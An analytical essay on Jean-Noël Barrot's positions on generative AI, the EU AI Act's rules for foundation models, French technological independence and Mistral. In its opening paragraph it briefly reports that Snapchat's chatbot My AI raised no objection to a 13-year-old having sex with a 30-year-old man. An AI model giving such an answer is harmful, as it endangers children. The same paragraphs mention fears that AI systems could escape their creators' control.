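Two deputies also sent him written questions about AI's dangers, and neither received a reply while he held the post. Emmanuelle Ménard asked on 16 May 2023 about job losses and about Snapchat's chatbot My AI, whose answers, she said, had raised no objection to a 13-year-old having sex with a man of 30. The economy ministry replied on 16 April 2024 that Snapchat risked fines under the Digital Services Act, and that the AI Act would require chatbot providers to tell users they were using an AI system.

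The other question, *Dérives potentielles de l'intelligence artificielle et de ChatGPT*, came from Jean-Philippe Ardouin, a member of the president's party, and was published on 13 June 2023. Ardouin mentioned experts' fears of a loss of control of civilisation and shared their concern that even the creators of such systems could not understand, predict or reliably control them. He asked how the government would protect internet users, especially the young. The question was flagged to the government as overdue in October 2023 and lapsed unanswered when the Assembly's term ended on 11 June 2024.

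## How did he weigh regulation against innovation and French independence?

Barrot thought France and Europe needed their own generative AI models, and that good rules would help them build some. In June 2023, when he thought the two aims conflicted, he put the models first. He had praised the AI Act in April and May, but then opposed the European Parliament's version because it placed duties on the makers of generative models whatever people used them for.

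### Why France needed its own models

He set out the argument most fully on 17 April at the Club Les Echos. The consultancy Wavestone, a partner in the event, wrote a summary that gives his reasoning but may not always use his words.

Barrot started from the idea that AI gives people access to knowledge. In his view, ChatGPT's answers give users a representation of what humanity knows, based on its designers' view of the world. He therefore thought French language and culture needed a place in such systems. He also thought France and Europe needed their own models to avoid depending on powers outside Europe.

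He added that citizens would accept AI only if it was useful. On 15 June, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, he cited an American study of customer service at a large software company. Workers with a GPT-like assistant became 14% more productive, and the least productive gained the most, according to the transcript of VivaTech's *Digital Sovereignty*.

In his answer to Portarrieu, which the Assemblée nationale published on 7 June, Barrot rejected dependence on powerful private interests and said he wanted tools shaped by French language and culture. About a week later he told Rolland that generative AI would spread through the whole economy and society, and that depending on powerful interests from outside Europe was "impensable" (unthinkable).

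The first version is an objection to private power, and the second is an objection to foreign power. If Mistral AI, the private French start-up he praised at VivaTech that same week, came to dominate Europe, that would be a problem under the first version but a success under the second.

His two arguments also support different measures. The cultural one is mainly about training data. It supports the use of French data more than French ownership, because an American company could train its model on more French text and a French company could train mostly on English. Reducing dependence does require French ownership, or at least a choice of suppliers, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw its product.

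Other speakers on the VivaTech panel gave more concrete examples of that danger than he did. Nathalie Collin, an executive at the postal company La Poste, said American companies had worked with GPT for six to nine months before it reached Europe. Olivier Sichel, deputy head of the public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, described banks that were locked into American cloud services while prices rose.

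### Money, data and computing power

Barrot told Portarrieu that France had the means. France 2030 had added 1.2 billion euros to the national AI strategy's 1.5 billion, and 600 French start-ups specialised in AI.

These figures describe French AI in general. Barrot said the part of the strategy on generative AI was still to come, and that President Macron would probably present it at VivaTech the following week. Rolland told him that of the world's eleven generative AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least a billion dollars, ten were American or Canadian and one was Israeli. Barrot answered that success took talent, data and computing power, and that all three were within reach.

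By late summer he was even more confident. According to MEDEF, he said at the employers' conference that the "priorité absolue" was for France to have its own generative AI tools in the coming months. He named the same three ingredients and said France had them all in abundance.

Barrot had a good case on talent. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, had earned his doctorate at Inria and worked at Google DeepMind before he founded the company in France. Barrot's case was weaker on computing power, which most start-ups rent through the cloud. At the same conference, he said that non-European companies crushed the cloud market and locked it up.

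He also did not mention funding, although in April he had called it a weakness. He said then that French start-ups could finance their first stages, but that Europe had few funds large enough to back their later growth. He pointed to two attempts to fix this: Scale-up Europe, whose funds had so far reached 4 billion euros, and the Tibi initiative, which had raised 6 billion by steering French insurers towards venture capital.

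### Could rules help innovators?

Associations of European start-ups and investors feared that a stricter AI law would slow them down. On 17 April, Barrot replied that regulation and innovation were compatible, and gave three examples.

Barrot said that common European rules on crypto-assets had created trust and a uniform market, and that American companies had become interested in Europe after the exchange FTX collapsed. In May he told Bénard-Crozat (2023), in *La France veut un développement des mondes virtuels conforme à ses valeurs*, that France's framework had inspired the European one.

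This argument applies only partly to AI. Crypto customers had just seen an exchange fail and wanted reassurance, whereas ChatGPT's users had not waited for any law. A hospital or a carmaker might wait, though, and Barrot made that case well at VivaTech. Buyers will hesitate if nobody knows who is liable when an AI system contributes to an accident, and the AI Act would settle who in the supply chain was responsible for what. He also said that common rules would let a start-up grow across the EU instead of facing a fragmented market.

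The Digital Markets Act was his second example. He told deputies in May that it imposed 26 obligations and prohibitions on the digital giants in advance, because ordinary competition cases took too long for such a fast-moving sector. For instance, a search engine could no longer favour its owner's other services in its results.

The Digital Markets Act helps newcomers because it doesn't apply to them. The AI Act would bind Mistral as well as OpenAI, so the comparison proves little about the AI Act. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Barrot himself said that the Digital Markets Act might not be able to handle competition problems in AI, according to MLex's *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues*.

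His third example of rules and innovation being compatible was the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a product for a limited time without the usual constraints. This is an odd example, because a sandbox works by suspending rules. Sandboxes also suit a medical program being tested in a few hospitals better than a general model meant for everyone. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's draft, which Barrot would soon criticise, also encouraged sandboxes.

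### From praise to "excessive"

In April, Barrot was proud that Europe was the first democracy to decide on a legal framework for AI. On 9 May he told the Assemblée nationale that he wanted legislators to strengthen the AI Act, and that ChatGPT had raised new questions about copyright, privacy and disinformation.

The AI Act was still changing as he spoke. The Council, which represents the member states, had adopted its position in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. The Parliament had not yet adopted its own, and systems like ChatGPT led its members to postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April and reconsider their draft, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

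The European Parliament's proposals for the AI Act added duties for providers of "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* quotes the definition: a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT fit this definition, and Mistral's would too.

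Barrot then told Politico that the Parliament's position was "excessive" and risked taking Europe out of the history of technology. AI Business, which relayed the interview, wrote that a vote expected the following week faced a delay. The Parliament voted on 14 June, so he probably spoke to Politico early that month. His wording also points to early June, because the "pressing obligation" to develop European models that AI Business reported closely matches the "ardente obligation" in his answer to Portarrieu.

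The European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). At VivaTech the next day, Barrot said he liked the Council's approach, which required documentation and audits only for sensitive uses. He objected that the Parliament had placed generative models, whatever their final use, under the constraints meant for the most sensitive uses. He thought this went too far and would hold back European development over the next few months, and said France would push back in the negotiations.

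He somewhat overstated the case, because the Parliament had written a separate list of duties for these models instead of classing them all as high-risk. Industry was divided. In *AI Act* (2023), the technology lobby CCIA Europe complained, as Barrot did, that the Parliament had departed from a risk-based approach. But in *'A text we can work with'* (2023), DigitalEurope, another industry association, called the draft a good basis for discussion. The European affairs committee of the French Senate had asked for specific duties on providers of general-purpose AI.

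The Parliament's reason was that other companies build on these models. According to a recital quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, each model can be reused in "countless" downstream systems. Products built on a flawed model may inherit the flaw, and the companies selling them often can't inspect or repair the model.

Rules that cover only uses create a problem for Barrot's own argument about liability. If a French start-up adapted an American model for use in hospitals, it would have to document and audit a system whose most important part belongs to someone else.

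Barrot's worry was also reasonable, since OpenAI could pay for compliance far more easily than a company founded a few weeks earlier. A law could address both concerns by setting stricter requirements for the largest models.

### Too strict and too weak

In the same Politico interview, Barrot also complained that the AI Act did not cover intellectual property, disinformation or privacy. The two complaints don't contradict each other outright, because a law can be too heavy in general and too light on particular points.

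But the Parliament's version did more to address these gaps than the Council's, which he preferred. It required generative AI systems to disclose that their content was AI-generated and treated systems used to influence voters as high-risk, according to Freshfields' *AI Act* (2023). Semafor's *Sober optimism about AI in the EU* (2023) reported that makers of services like ChatGPT would have to reveal details of their training data, which authors need to find out whether a company has used their work.

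A more basic difficulty is that copyright and privacy problems begin when a company trains a model, before anyone knows what people will use it for. A law that regulates only uses can't address them. To strengthen the AI Act on copyright, legislators had to impose duties on model makers regardless of use, which is what Barrot rejected in the Parliament's text. The industry blog Project DISCO was more consistent, since it opposed both the rules for foundation models and the copyright requirements.

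On 17 April, Barrot had said that separate laws would have to deal with authors' rights and personal data. Those laws could protect creators even if the AI Act covered only uses of AI, but then he had little reason to criticise the act for leaving creators out.

### The Act after 2023

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for foundation models to fall under a code of conduct instead of rules in the act. Companies would publish technical information about their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. Barrot had made the same argument in June but reached a less radical conclusion.

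They did not get their way, because the political agreement that negotiators reached on 9 December kept binding rules for general-purpose models. IRIS's *Will the AI Act help or hinder Europe's catch up* reports that the compromise did include a fairly broad exemption for open-source developers, and that Barrot welcomed the agreement as one that would preserve Europe's abilities in AI.

The final act sets stricter requirements for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which it presumes to pose a systemic risk. It also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office, as a reply to the French Sénat explains. Barrot therefore got some of the copyright protection he had asked for, but through a legal obligation on model providers, an approach he had opposed.

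France kept trying to lighten the rules. In a paper dated 20 January 2025, it asked the Commission to revise the threshold for systemic risk before model providers' duties took effect on 2 August, according to MLex. That November, it joined Germany in calling for a one-year pause on the rules for high-risk uses, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package that postpones those high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. So the duties on model makers that Barrot had resisted came into force before the ones he had praised, on sensitive uses.

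He has not revised his view. In *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (January 2025), the left-wing deputy Bernalicis asked about reports that France had secretly pressed in 2023 for exceptions to the act's limits on facial recognition and similar surveillance. Barrot, by then foreign minister, confirmed that France had asked for exemptions. He said France had opposed some provisions because they would have left Europe reliant on American and Chinese tools for years, and others because they intruded on national security, which is the responsibility of the member states. In 2023 he had used mass surveillance as his example of what the act would forbid, without mentioning any exemption for the state.

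He also told Bernalicis that whoever designs a tool always has more influence over its use than whoever regulates it. He had made much the same argument to the employers in 2023, saying that technological dominance comes before dominance in setting rules. "Always" is too strong, because the Garante got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month even though Italy had no rival model to offer.

### Mistral and European dependence

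Mistral is the best test of Barrot's hopes. In June 2023 it raised what he called Europe's largest ever seed round, a start-up's first major financing. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reports that the public investment bank Bpifrance took part, and that Mistral said it intended to comply fully with the AI Act and open its models to everyone. The article also cites the precedent of Quaero, a publicly funded Franco-German search engine that was meant to compete with the American ones but failed in 2013.

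Mistral released its first model in September 2023, so France got its own generative model within the few months Barrot had allowed. In February 2024 the company agreed to distribute its models through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft made a small investment in it. The deal made sense for a start-up that needed customers, but it shows how hard it is to build a European model without American infrastructure.

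Europe as a whole still depends on foreign technology. In June 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister delegate for AI, argued that the suspension of models from the American company Anthropic would help Europe reduce this dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). Euronews' *Sommet IA de Dublin* (2026) reported that in November EU leaders were still discussing how to catch up with the United States and China.
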